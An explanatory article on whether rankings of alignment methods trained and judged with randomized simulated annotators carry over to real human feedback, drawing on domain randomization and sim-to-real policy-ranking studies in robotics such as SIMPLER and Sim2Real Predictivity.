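# Randomized simulated feedback and whether rankings of alignment methods carry over to real human feedback

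## What does it mean for a ranking of alignment methods to transfer to human feedback?

Developers train chat assistants partly on human preferences. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and a training procedure uses many thousands of these picks to move the model toward answers that people like. There are several such procedures, and each one, together with its settings, is an alignment method. Comparing methods fairly requires repeatedly collecting new human picks, so researchers often use a cheaper simulated annotator, a program (usually a prompted language model) that picks in the person's place. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of an AI label at under a cent.

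The saving from simulated annotators is useful only if the method that performs best with them also performs best with people. One proposal for making this more likely is to randomize the simulated annotators so that they disagree with one another, and with their own earlier judgments, about as much as people do. This resembles domain randomization in robotics, where engineers randomly vary a simulator's parameters so that the real world falls within the range of variation a robot was trained on. Whether randomizing the annotators preserves the ranking of methods is an empirical question and partly a mathematical one.

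### Learning from pairwise feedback

A language model trained only on web text continues whatever text it receives, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers mostly fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example instructions paired with good answers. The methods below start from the resulting SFT model.

Developers next draw two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, from the SFT model for an instruction $x$, and an annotator chooses between them. The record of that choice is a preference label. People's labels are inconsistent, since two people can disagree about a pair and one person can change their mind, so a method needs some way to get from erratic choices to a stable measure of quality. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden score $r$ and supposes that

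$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the annotator prefers $y_1$, which depends only on the difference in scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%.

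A reward model is a language model modified to output a single number, $r$. Developers train it by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$ over the labelled pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, so the loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the other. The trained model can then score answers that no annotator has seen. For InstructGPT, whose recipe later models followed, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts and then used it to score answers to 31,000 prompts during the final stage. According to Lambert, current recipes add heavy training on problems with checkable answers, and some then merge several specialist models into one, so preference learning is now one stage among several.

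Four alignment methods come up repeatedly in this literature:

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) generates answers, scores them with the reward model and shifts the language model toward the high scorers. It caps the size of each step, and a penalty on distance from the SFT model keeps it from drifting too far.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimization) does without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, taking the SFT model's own probabilities as the baseline.
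- **Best-of-n sampling** leaves the model's weights alone. It draws n answers at the time of use and returns the one with the highest reward.
- **Expert iteration** generates best-of-n answers to new instructions and fine-tunes the model on them.

All but DPO depend on an explicit reward model, which only estimates what annotators want. If a method raises the estimated score too far, true quality begins to fall, which researchers call overoptimization. DPO fits a reward model implicitly and is prone to the same problem. The methods also differ in how strongly they optimize. According to Lambert, PPO typically moves a model much farther from its starting point than best-of-n sampling does. Rankings are a particular concern because a flaw in the labels may hurt some methods more than others, and if it hurts the best method most, the order can change.

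### Two pipelines and four combinations

The standard score for a finished model is its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its output to that of a fixed reference model. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this score to define the field's central measure of success, ranking transfer. A method $M$ is an algorithm with its settings. A researcher trains $M$ on simulated preferences to get a model $M_{\text{sim}}$, and simulated annotators measure its win rate. The researcher also trains $M$ on human preferences to get $M_{\text{human}}$, and people measure that model's win rate. Doing this for every method produces two rankings, and ranking transfer is the agreement between them.

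The choice of method carries over, not the trained models. Someone who finds that PPO ranks highest in simulation can discard the model trained on simulated feedback, buy human labels, and run PPO again on those.

Two sources of labels and two kinds of judge make four combinations:

| Training labels | Judge | What the combination measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | The order a researcher sees in simulation |
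| Human | Human | The order the researcher wants to know |
| Simulated | Human | How well people like models trained on simulated labels |
| Human | Simulated | How a simulated judge scores models trained on real preferences |

Testing whether a ranking transfers means comparing the top two rows. Many studies replace people only in the training or only in the judging.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tests the training half by comparing models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to models trained the same way on AI labels (RLAIF). People preferred the AI-labelled model's summaries to the SFT model's 71% of the time. The figure for the human-labelled model was 73%, and the two came out even when compared directly. On a harmlessness task, 88% of the AI-labelled model's replies were harmless, against 76% for the human-labelled model. These results are encouraging for training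 models cheaply, but they compare two sources of labels and don't show whether PPO would beat DPO under both.

Other studies keep the systems fixed and change only the judge. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five language models judge 4,000 head-to-head comparisons among nine systems, then compared the resulting rankings with human votes using Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so the two best judges, at 0.889, each had two pairs in the wrong order, while the worst, at 0.167, had fifteen. In *PRISM-X*, a study of personalised assistants, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 real people and simulated copies of them judge the same four models. The simulated users recovered the overall order of the models but predicted individual judgements poorly.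 Kirk and colleagues also observe that researchers typically evaluate personalisation methods with simulated users alone.

Even if a simulated judge orders human-trained models just as people do, and people put the simulation-trained models in the right order, the simulated judge might still misorder the simulation-trained models. Those models were trained to score well with that same judge, so the method that does this best will look better than it is. Only running both pipelines from end to end rules this out, and few do it because of the cost. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $3,000 to label 10,000 instructions, and then $242 for every model that people evaluated. That is affordable for one comparison but less so for a research programme that tries dozens of variants.

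### Training a model, predicting a score, ordering methods

People who call a simulator good may mean that it trains a good model, that it predicts the score people would give a model, or that it ranks methods in the right order. A simulator can easily do one of these and fail at another.

Dubois and colleagues say that their goal is "not to train a good model with simulated data". A PPO model trained on their deliberately variable annotators won 43% of human comparisons, one percentage point less than the SFT model it started from, whereas one trained on a single, consistent GPT-4 annotator won 50%. This makes the consistent annotator the better choice for training a model to deploy, but it doesn't show which annotator ranks methods better.

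Predicting methods' scores is also different from ranking them. A simulator that underestimates every method's win rate by ten points still ranks the methods correctly, but one that is within two points of the truth on every method can reverse the order of two methods that are three points apart. Roboticists face the same choice between accurate scores and accurate rankings when they test a policy, the program that selects a robot's actions, in a physics simulator. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) wanted a simulator in which the policy that does better on the real robot also does better in simulation, rather than an exact copy of real behaviour.

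The order of the methods matters most when choosing one, but the size of the differences between them probably matters too. For example, a researcher deciding whether PPO's advantage justifies its extra engineering needs some idea of how large that advantage is.

### Measuring the agreement between two orders

Suppose that $n$ methods have human win rates $h_1,\dots,h_n$ and simulated win rates $s_1,\dots,s_n$, with averages $\bar h$ and $\bar s$. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs $(h_i, s_i)$ follow a straight line:

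$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}.$$

The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. When no two methods tie, it reduces to

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s rank with people and its rank in simulation. Both correlations run from −1 to 1.

Li and colleagues found both wanting for judging simulators and proposed the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

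$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j}\ |h_i-h_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(s_i<s_j)\neq(h_i<h_j)\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the simulator puts methods $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each method, MMRV takes the largest real gap among its misordered pairs, then averages these values over all methods. Lower is better, and zero means the simulator ordered every pair correctly.

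An invented example shows how the measures behave. Three simulators score four methods, A to D, whose human win rates are in the table. The first simulator swaps two methods that are close in quality, the second swaps two that are far apart, and the third gets the order right but distorts the gaps between methods.

| | Human | Close swap | Distant swap | Distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% | 60% | 95% |
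| B | 58% | 60% | 58% | 40% |
| C | 52% | 52% | 30% | 35% |
| D | 30% | 30% | 52% | 34% |
| **Spearman** | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| **Pearson** | | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| **MMRV** | | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Either swap moves two methods by one rank each, so $\sum d_i^2 = 2$ and Spearman's correlation is $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. The correlation is the same for both swaps, although one reverses a real difference of two points and the other a real difference of 22.

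Pearson correlation is calculated from deviations from the mean. The human win rates average 50, so their deviations are 10, 8, 2 and −20, and the squares of these sum to 568. Each swapping simulator has the same four deviations in a different order, so the denominator is 568 for both. The numerator is 80 + 80 + 4 + 400 = 564 for the close swap and 100 + 64 − 40 − 40 = 84 for the distant one. The correlations are therefore 0.99 and 0.15, so Pearson does separate the two simulators. But the distorted simulator's correlation is only 0.54, because its win rates don't have a straight-line relationship with the human ones, even though using it would lead nobody to a wrong choice.

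MMRV is an average over the four methods. It is 0.01 for the close swap, where A and B each receive 0.02 and the other two methods receive zero. It is 0.11 for the distant swap, where C and D each receive 0.22, and zero for the distorted simulator.

The small penalty for the close swap seems right, because a two-point gap may be due to chance. On the 805-instruction test that Dubois and colleagues used, a typical win rate had a margin of about 1.7 points either way. However, if all the methods in a comparison lie within two points of each other, MMRV cannot exceed 0.02 even for a simulator that ranks them at random, so a low value means little unless the methods really differ. None of the three measures specifically checks whether the winner is right, either. The distant swap has by far the worst MMRV but still correctly puts A first, while the close swap puts B first.

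### Why randomizing might help, and why it might not

Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. A single prompted model gives much the same label every time, so learning from its labels is easier than learning from people's. A method that handles inconsistent labels badly could therefore do well in simulation but poorly with human feedback. Dubois and colleagues made their simulated annotators vary for roughly this reason. They used an annotator pool, a set of different simulated annotators that take turns judging, and added label noise by randomly flipping some labels. A pool should also partly reduce the effect of any quirk that only one annotator has.

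The argument against is that simulated annotators can share a bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes AI feedback as replacing the human probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ with an AI's, and warns that bias in the AI judge can distort the training objective. Pooling annotators averages out their quirks only if those quirks are independent. If every annotator favours long answers, the pool will too, however many annotators it holds and however often they disagree on particular pairs. The one pooled result in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* also gives little support for pooling. A majority vote of the five judges reached a tau of 0.778, below the 0.889 of the two best judges on their own, though with nine systems that is a difference of two pairs.

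Randomness could also do harm if the simulated annotators are more erratic than people, or erratic about different things. A method that makes good use of the consistency in real labels would then be at a disadvantage. The amount and kind of variation are therefore simulator settings that need to be checked against human annotators.

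## What does domain randomization do in robotics, and when does it work?

Real robots are slow to train and easy to break, so engineers often train them in physics simulators, where thousands of copies can practise at once. A policy trained this way tends to do worse on the real machine, because the simulator gets some masses, frictions or delays wrong and omits other effects. Roboticists call this drop in performance the sim-to-real gap. Domain randomization narrows it by varying the simulator during training, so that the policy cannot depend on one set of errors.

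### The procedure

Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, review the choices an engineer has to make. In its basic form the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose which simulator parameters to vary, such as the friction of a surface or the delay before a motor responds.
2. Choose a range for each parameter, and a probability distribution over that range (often uniform).
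3. At the start of each practice episode, draw a new value for every parameter and hold it until the episode ends.
4. Train a single policy on all the episodes.

Ordinary training maximizes $J(\theta,\xi_0)$, the expected reward of a policy with weights $\theta$ in a simulator with fixed parameters $\xi_0$. Domain randomization maximizes the average over the distribution $p$ from which the engineer draws parameters:

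$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big].$$

The third step keeps the values fixed within an episode partly for physical reasons. If a simulator resized a stack of cubes at every instant, the cubes would overlap or float apart. Resampling the values at each time step would also make the training signal much noisier.

### From random textures to a Rubik's Cube

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1995 Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors, which Muratore and colleagues consider arguably the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics. The modern form, which varies the simulator's own parameters, spread after Tobin, Fong and colleagues used it to train an object detector in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their simulated scenes looked nothing like a real table, because every surface had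 a random colour, gradient or checker pattern, and the camera, the lights and up to ten irrelevant objects changed from image to image. They reasoned that with enough variety, the real world "may appear to the model as just another variation".

The detector's average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot arm using two of the detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 textures. Leaving irrelevant objects out of the training images raised the error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, but leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

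In the same year, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng et al., 2017) applied the method to physics. A robot arm had to push a puck to a target, and the researchers varied 95 parameters in simulation, including the mass of each arm segment, which ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value. With randomization, a policy with memory succeeded in 91% of simulated trials and 89% of real ones. Without it, a simpler policy with no memory succeeded in 51% of simulated trials and none of ten real ones. Randomization raised its real success rate to 67%. The choice of parameters mattered here too. When the researchers stopped varying the time between actions, the memory policy's real success rate fell from 89% to 29%, while fixing the segment masses lowered it only to 64%.

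Researchers still had to choose the ranges by hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) automated this choice. Its algorithm starts with every parameter at a single value, measured on the real robot where possible. It then repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and measures the policy's performance. If average performance exceeds an upper threshold, the algorithm widens the range, and if it falls below a lower threshold, the algorithm narrows the range. The policy therefore trains in harder simulators only after it performs well in easier ones.

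On a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target orientations, their most heavily randomized policy averaged 32 successes in a row on the real hand, out of a possible 50. The team's earlier hand-tuned policy had averaged about 19. Randomization was even more important for the vision system. It reduced the error in the cube's estimated orientation from 129° to 7.8° on real images, while increasing it from 4° to 6.5° in simulation.

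### Why training on many simulators can work

These successes had little explanation until Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) analysed the method mathematically in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*. They describe each simulator setting as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The simulator is a set of $M$ MDPs that differ only in those probabilities. The main assumption is that one of these MDPs, $\mathcal{M}^*$, is the real world, although nobody knows which.

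Chen and colleagues suppose that training succeeds perfectly and finds $\pi_{DR}$, the policy with the highest average reward over the whole set. They then compare it, in the real world, with the best possible policy for the real world:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{DR}) = V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*} - V^{\pi_{DR}}_{\mathcal{M}^*},$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward over an episode of $H$ steps. The worst possible gap is of order $H$, which means losing a fixed amount at every step.

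Their proof starts with a different policy, which uses its first steps to identify the MDP it is in and then acts accordingly. Suppose this policy loses at most $C$ in any of the $M$ processes. Since $\pi_{DR}$ has the highest average reward, its average loss is also at most $C$, so its losses over all $M$ processes sum to at most $MC$. Each loss is measured against the best policy for that process, so none can be negative. The real-world gap is one of these losses, so it is also at most $MC$.

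How large $C$ is depends on how easily a policy can tell the processes apart. If every two processes differ clearly somewhere, the gap grows only logarithmically with the length of the episode. In the general case Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{DR}) = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log (MH)}\right),$$

where $D$ limits the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. Because the bound grows roughly with the square root of $H$, the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. It also grows with the number of candidate simulators. Ignoring the logarithm, four times as many candidates make the bound eight times as large.

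This result requires a policy with memory. It can infer the friction from how the puck slid a moment ago and adjust, while a policy without memory has to use one compromise for every surface. Chen and colleagues show that in the worst case such a compromise keeps losing reward at every step, however long the episode.

Real parameters usually vary continuously, so the chance of drawing exactly the right values is zero. For this case the number of candidates drops out, and the bound takes the form

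$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{DR}) \le \frac{C}{\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)} + L\epsilon.$$

Here $\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)$ is the probability that a random draw lands within distance $\epsilon$ of the real world, and $L$ limits how fast the policy's reward changes with distance. The guarantee is therefore weak if draws during training rarely land that close to the real world.

With many parameters, random draws will hardly ever land close to reality. Suppose a draw counts as close when every parameter falls inside a window one tenth as wide as its range. One uniform draw in a hundred is then close with two parameters, but only one in ten billion with ten. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, writing that frequent sampling near reality is "hardly the case" in continuous settings. They analyse an alternative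 that trains to minimise the worst-case gap over all the simulators, which removes the need to sample near reality often but still requires reality to be somewhere in the set.

Peng and colleagues' robot arm still worked with 95 parameters, probably because the bound covers the worst case, while in practice many parameters barely affect the task, so a random draw only has to be close to the real values of the few that do. The theory explains how randomization can work but is too loose to predict how well a given robot will do.

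### Fitting the distribution to real data

If uniform draws are usually far from reality, one remedy is to use real measurements to decide where to draw. In offline domain randomization, engineers record a robot's behaviour first and fit the distribution to those records before training begins. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, treat this as a maximum-likelihood problem. Each record $i$ holds a state $s_i$, the action $a_i$ taken there and the state $s'_i$ that followed. The fitted distribution $p_\phi$ is the one that makes the records most probable:

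$$\hat\phi = \arg\max_{\phi} \sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s'_i \mid s_i,a_i)\big].$$

They use a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and prove that, as the records accumulate, its centre converges on the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. Eventually more than half of all draws land within any chosen distance of the true parameters, so by the argument above, the penalty for rarely sampling near them is at most a factor of two.

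The proof requires that the true parameters belong to the simulator's family and that the records contain enough information to identify them. For example, records of a robot that never lifts anything contain no evidence about how it handles heavy loads. Without such evidence, the fit converges only to a set of distributions that explain the records equally well. If the real system is outside the family, the method still returns the best-fitting member, but a good fit to the records doesn't ensure that a policy trained on that member will work.

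### Missing physics and excessive ranges

If a simulator omits something important, no range of values for its existing parameters will cover reality. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, had this problem with a four-legged robot. Their original simulator had an inaccurate motor model and no delay between sensing and acting, while the real robot's delay was typically 15 to 19 milliseconds. They trained 100 controllers in this simulator and another 100 with random pushes added to make them robust. The best three from each group performed well in simulation but poorly on the robot. Controllers trained with random pushes performed about as well on the robot as in simulation only after the team corrected the motor model and added the delay.

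That comparison used random pushes rather than random parameters, but Tan and colleagues found in other tests that the two had similar effects. Randomization did help once the simulator was accurate. Controllers trained with randomization and a smaller set of sensor inputs stayed upright in all nine real-world runs.

Current practice follows the same pattern. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a four-legged robot trained with modest variation of 5 to 20% in quantities such as body mass and foot friction, together with a neural network that imitates the real motors. Transfer to the robot was difficult before the team added that network. In their survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) treat correcting the simulator as a complement to randomization and note that ranges are still chosen largely by trial and error.

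Ranges can also be too wide. Tan and colleagues' randomized controllers performed more evenly across simulated conditions but scored lower on average, because they had learned to move cautiously. Akkaya and colleagues found that training took longer with wider fixed ranges, and they suspect that very wide ranges would make a hard task impossible to learn.

Sometimes randomization is unnecessary. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies for a four-legged robot without it, and the policies worked on the real robot. One policy could trot with a 10 kg load that was absent from training. An earlier team had failed to transfer similar gaits directly to the same robot model. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to design choices, including softer motor control and giving the policy an estimate of body velocity. They advise randomizing only the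 parameters that tests have shown to matter.

### The same conditions for simulated annotators

Each part of the procedure has a rough counterpart when the simulator is a set of annotators:

| | Robot simulator | Simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Friction, mass, delay | Underlying model, prompt, persona, rate of label noise |
| Range | Friction from 0.5 to 1.25 | The models and prompts in the annotator pool |
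| One draw | One episode | One judgement |
| Real system | One robot | A population of people |
| Coverage | The robot's true values lie inside the ranges | The pool includes the ways in which people actually judge |

Coverage is harder to check for simulated annotators than for robots. An engineer can weigh a robot's leg and set the range of simulated weights around the result. A researcher who rewrites an annotator's prompt doesn't know in advance how the change will affect its judgements, so they have to measure the range of judgements from the labels.

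In an invented example, an annotator's taste for length is the number of points that 100 extra words add to an answer's hidden score. If the simulated annotators range from 0.3 to 0.6 and most real people fall between −0.1 and 0.2, the simulation leaves out most people. Adding label noise doesn't fix this, because it makes the simulated annotators' choices less consistent but they still prefer longer answers. Similarly, the random pushes in Tan and colleagues' experiment could not make up for a missing delay.

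Memory is also less useful here. A robot can learn about the floor while walking on it, but a model that gives a single answer has no chance to learn about its judge before it finishes. It must choose one compromise for the whole pool of judges, and Chen and colleagues' favourable result fails in that case. A long conversation gives the model more information about its judge.

Offline fitting carries over more directly, since a researcher can collect some human labels and adjust the pool until it reproduces them. But the labels must be informative enough to distinguish between different populations. Suppose 70% of labels favour the first answer in a pair. It might be that 70% of people always prefer that answer, or that everyone prefers it but chooses the other one 30% of the time. With one label per person, these populations look identical, so the researcher would need repeated judgements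 from the same people to tell them apart.

A robot has one true set of parameters, so the spread of the fitted distribution reflects the engineer's uncertainty and should shrink as data accumulate. But annotators differ from one another, so a well-fitted annotator pool should stay varied however much data the researcher collects.

### One robust policy or the right order of methods

Roboticists developed domain randomization to produce one policy that works, and the theory is about that policy. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the best policy for the randomized simulator. Two methods that both did this would score equally well in the simulator, but real methods fall short of the best policy, and their ranking depends on how far and in which situations. If two policies are each guaranteed to be within ten points of the best possible real score, either could still be ahead by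 up to ten points.

A simulated pool that includes every kind of real annotator can still rank two methods in the wrong order if the proportions are wrong. For example, a model trained with method A might win 70%, 70% and 40% of comparisons with three kinds of annotator, while a model trained with method B wins 55% with each. If the pool draws the three kinds equally often, A averages 60% and ranks first. But if the third kind makes up 60% of real people and the other two 20% each, A's average among real people is 52%, and B ranks first.

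Akkaya and colleagues compared two block-turning policies whose ranking reversed between simulation and the real robot hand. One was trained on manually chosen ranges of simulation settings, and the other was trained for the same time on automatically widened ranges. The first was slightly ahead in simulation, with 42.5 successes in a row against 40.5, but on the real hand it averaged 2.7 against 13.3. The simulated test used the manually chosen ranges, so the first policy was tested on the conditions it had trained on. Similarly, a model trained on one simulated annotator's labels has an advantage when that annotator is also the judge.

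Policies do not always change order between simulation and the real world. Peng and colleagues' four policies ranked the same in both, although the middle two were too close on the real arm (70% in 20 trials and 67% in 12) for their order there to mean much.

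## Do randomized robot simulators rank policies the way real robots do?

In 2019 the Habitat Challenge ranked navigation policies entirely in simulation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) asked whether such a ranking would hold on a real robot. They trained nine policies to reach a given point in an unfamiliar room, made a 3D scan of a real room, and ran every policy in both the scan and the room. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

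The sim-to-real correlation coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the policies' simulated and real scores. Under the competition's settings, it was 0.18 for success rate. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. For a score that also rewards short routes, the coefficient was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies were in the wrong order in simulation.

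### Policies that slid along walls

Much of the problem came from how the simulator handled collisions. When the virtual robot hit an obstacle, it slid along the surface instead of stopping, and the policies had learned to take shortcuts by sliding. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line, even where that line passed through a wall, so some routes were recorded as shorter than the shortest possible route. The real robot stops when its bump sensors touch something, so it couldn't take these shortcuts.

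Kadian and colleagues then reran the simulated tests under 22 settings, combining sliding on or off with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting, with no sliding and no random error, raised the coefficient from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for the route score, and reduced misordered pairs from nine to five. They chose this setting using the same nine policies and room, so the coefficient would probably be somewhat lower for new policies.

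Setting the random error to zero worked best, which is surprising because real robots never move exactly as commanded and the error model came from measurements of this type of robot. Kadian and colleagues suspect that the model didn't fit the conditions in their room. The same noise still seems to have helped in training, so noise that makes a policy more robust doesn't necessarily make a simulator better at comparing policies. For each of the three kinds of camera input they tried, a policy trained with the full noise scored higher on the real robot than one trained with half as much.

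### Copying the conditions of the real test

In *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) compared five pretrained vision networks, which turn camera images into features that a robot policy can use. For each of four tasks, such as opening a drawer, they trained some policies on real demonstrations and tested them on a real robot, and trained others on simulated demonstrations and tested them in simulation. The equivalent in alignment is running a method from start to finish on human feedback and again on simulated feedback.

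They first compared the real results with the networks' scores on CortexBench, an existing collection of simulated tasks. The coefficient was −0.475, so higher benchmark scores tended to go with lower real ones. They then used simulations that copied their own experiment. The scenes resembled the real ones, and each policy learned from as many demonstrations as its real counterpart. They also tested the last version of each policy instead of the one that did best in validation, because picking the best version on a real robot would take too many trials. The coefficient rose to 0.895.

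That figure overstates how well the simulation ranked the networks. Each data point is one network on one task, so the coefficient is high partly because the same tasks were easy in both settings. Averaging each network's published success rates over the four tasks gives a fairer test:

| Vision network | Simulated average | Real average |
|---|---|---|
| VC-1 Base | 68.5% | 71.0% |
| VC-1 Large | 66.3% | 56.3% |
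| MVP | 63.5% | 53.3% |
| R3M | 63.0% | 64.5% |
| CLIP | 57.0% | 53.5% |

The same policy came first in simulation and on the real robots, but the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.5. R3M came second on the real robots and fourth in simulation.

Even so, the simulator was much better for comparing methods than for training policies to deploy. Silwal and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on the real arm, and those that had reached a target position in 80 to 97% of simulated trials failed every time.

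### Matching the scene or randomizing it

Li and colleagues directly tested whether randomizing a simulator helps it rank policies. They built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of scenes where real robots had already been tested, and used it to run policies trained on real data. The six policies that controlled a Google robot were RT-1 at three stages of training, the related models RT-1-X and RT-2-X, and a separate model, Octo-Base.

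A policy trained only on real camera images may fail in simulation just because the scene looks unrealistic. Li and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, visual matching, makes the simulated scene look like the real one. They pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects, copied textures from photographs onto those objects, and adjusted the robot arm's colours to match real videos.

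The alternative, variant aggregation, follows domain randomization. Li and colleagues started with a basic simulated scene and made two variations each of the background, the lighting, the number of irrelevant objects and the table surface. A policy's score was its average success over all the variants. Even if no single variant looked realistic, the average might still be a fair estimate of the policy's success in reality.

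Visual matching ranked the policies more accurately than variant aggregation. Its average MMRV, which penalizes each misordered pair by the gap in the two policies' real-world performance, was 0.056 versus 0.143. Its average Pearson correlation was 0.924 versus 0.778.

| Task | MMRV, matched | MMRV, randomized | Pearson, matched | Pearson, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can | 0.031 | 0.084 | 0.976 | 0.960 |
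| Move one object near another | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.855 | 0.887 |
| Drawer tasks | 0.027 | 0.235 | 0.942 | 0.486 |
| **Average** | **0.056** | **0.143** | **0.924** | **0.778** |

Most of the difference between randomized and matched simulation comes from the drawer results. On the object-moving task, randomizing did as well as matching on MMRV and slightly better on correlation. Even with the drawer results included, randomized simulation was far better than using no simulator. Without one, Li and colleagues ranked the policies by how accurately each one predicted recorded robot movements, which gave an average MMRV of 0.375.

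The drawer row combines two tasks. One is opening and closing drawers, for which the success rates were:

| Policy | Real robot | Matched | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 87% | 73% | 32% |
| RT-1, 15% of training | 80% | 57% | 27% |
| RT-1-X | 63% | 60% | 29% |
| RT-2-X | 48% | 25% | 35% |
| Octo-Base | 33% | 23% | 1% |
| RT-1, start of training | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The fully trained RT-1 beat RT-2-X by 39 points on the real robot, but RT-2-X came first by three points in the randomized scenes. RT-1's success rate was 55 points lower there than on the real robot, while RT-2-X's was 13 points lower. On the other drawer task, which also involved putting an apple in the drawer, RT-2-X again moved up, from fourth place on the real robot to first in the randomized scenes.

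Octo-Base also fell below the barely trained RT-1, but that reversal is less certain. Operators stopped the real test of the barely trained policy after two trials because it might have damaged the robot, and Li and colleagues recorded its success rate as zero.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that some policies are more sensitive than others to unrealistic images, and the randomized scenes looked less realistic than the matched ones. The average score over many randomized scenes therefore reflects both how well a policy opens drawers and how well it tolerates unrealistic images. RT-2-X may have coped better because it builds on a model trained on large amounts of web data, though they didn't test this.

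However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of randomness, because the randomized scenes varied around a basic scene that looked less like the real one. Visual matching also included a little variation. A robot arm's colour appears to change as it moves, so Li and colleagues averaged the results over four colourings based on real videos. Varying scenes widely around a matched scene would have tested randomization better.

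Making a scene more realistic did not always help either. In a smaller test with three policies on the drawers, MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching, 0.050 with full matching, and 0.142 when the background and drawer were matched but the robot arm was not. Li and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between parts of the scene disrupted the policies.

Changes to the physics mattered less. Li and colleagues varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction from 0.25 to 2. Across all their physics tests, the policies' success rates changed by up to 15%, but on the can task MMRV stayed at 0.031 for every combination of mass and friction. Presumably a slippery gripper hinders all the policies about equally, while an odd background hinders some much more than others.

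### Failing for the same reasons

Varying the simulated scene can also be useful when the results aren't averaged. Li and colleagues measured how much each change to the scene hurt a policy, and found that the simulator often predicted the real effect. Unfamiliar patterned tabletops lowered success by 25% on the real robot and 24% in simulation, while plain ones lowered it by 4% and 2%. In simulation, Octo-Base also seemed unusually sensitive to the look of the robot arm. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success at picking up a can fell from 29% to zero, while RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%.

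*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) extends this idea by comparing three simulators, SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM. The researchers tested five recent vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The policies attempted up to nine tabletop tasks under four kinds of change: the scene's appearance, the objects' positions, the instruction's wording and the objects themselves.

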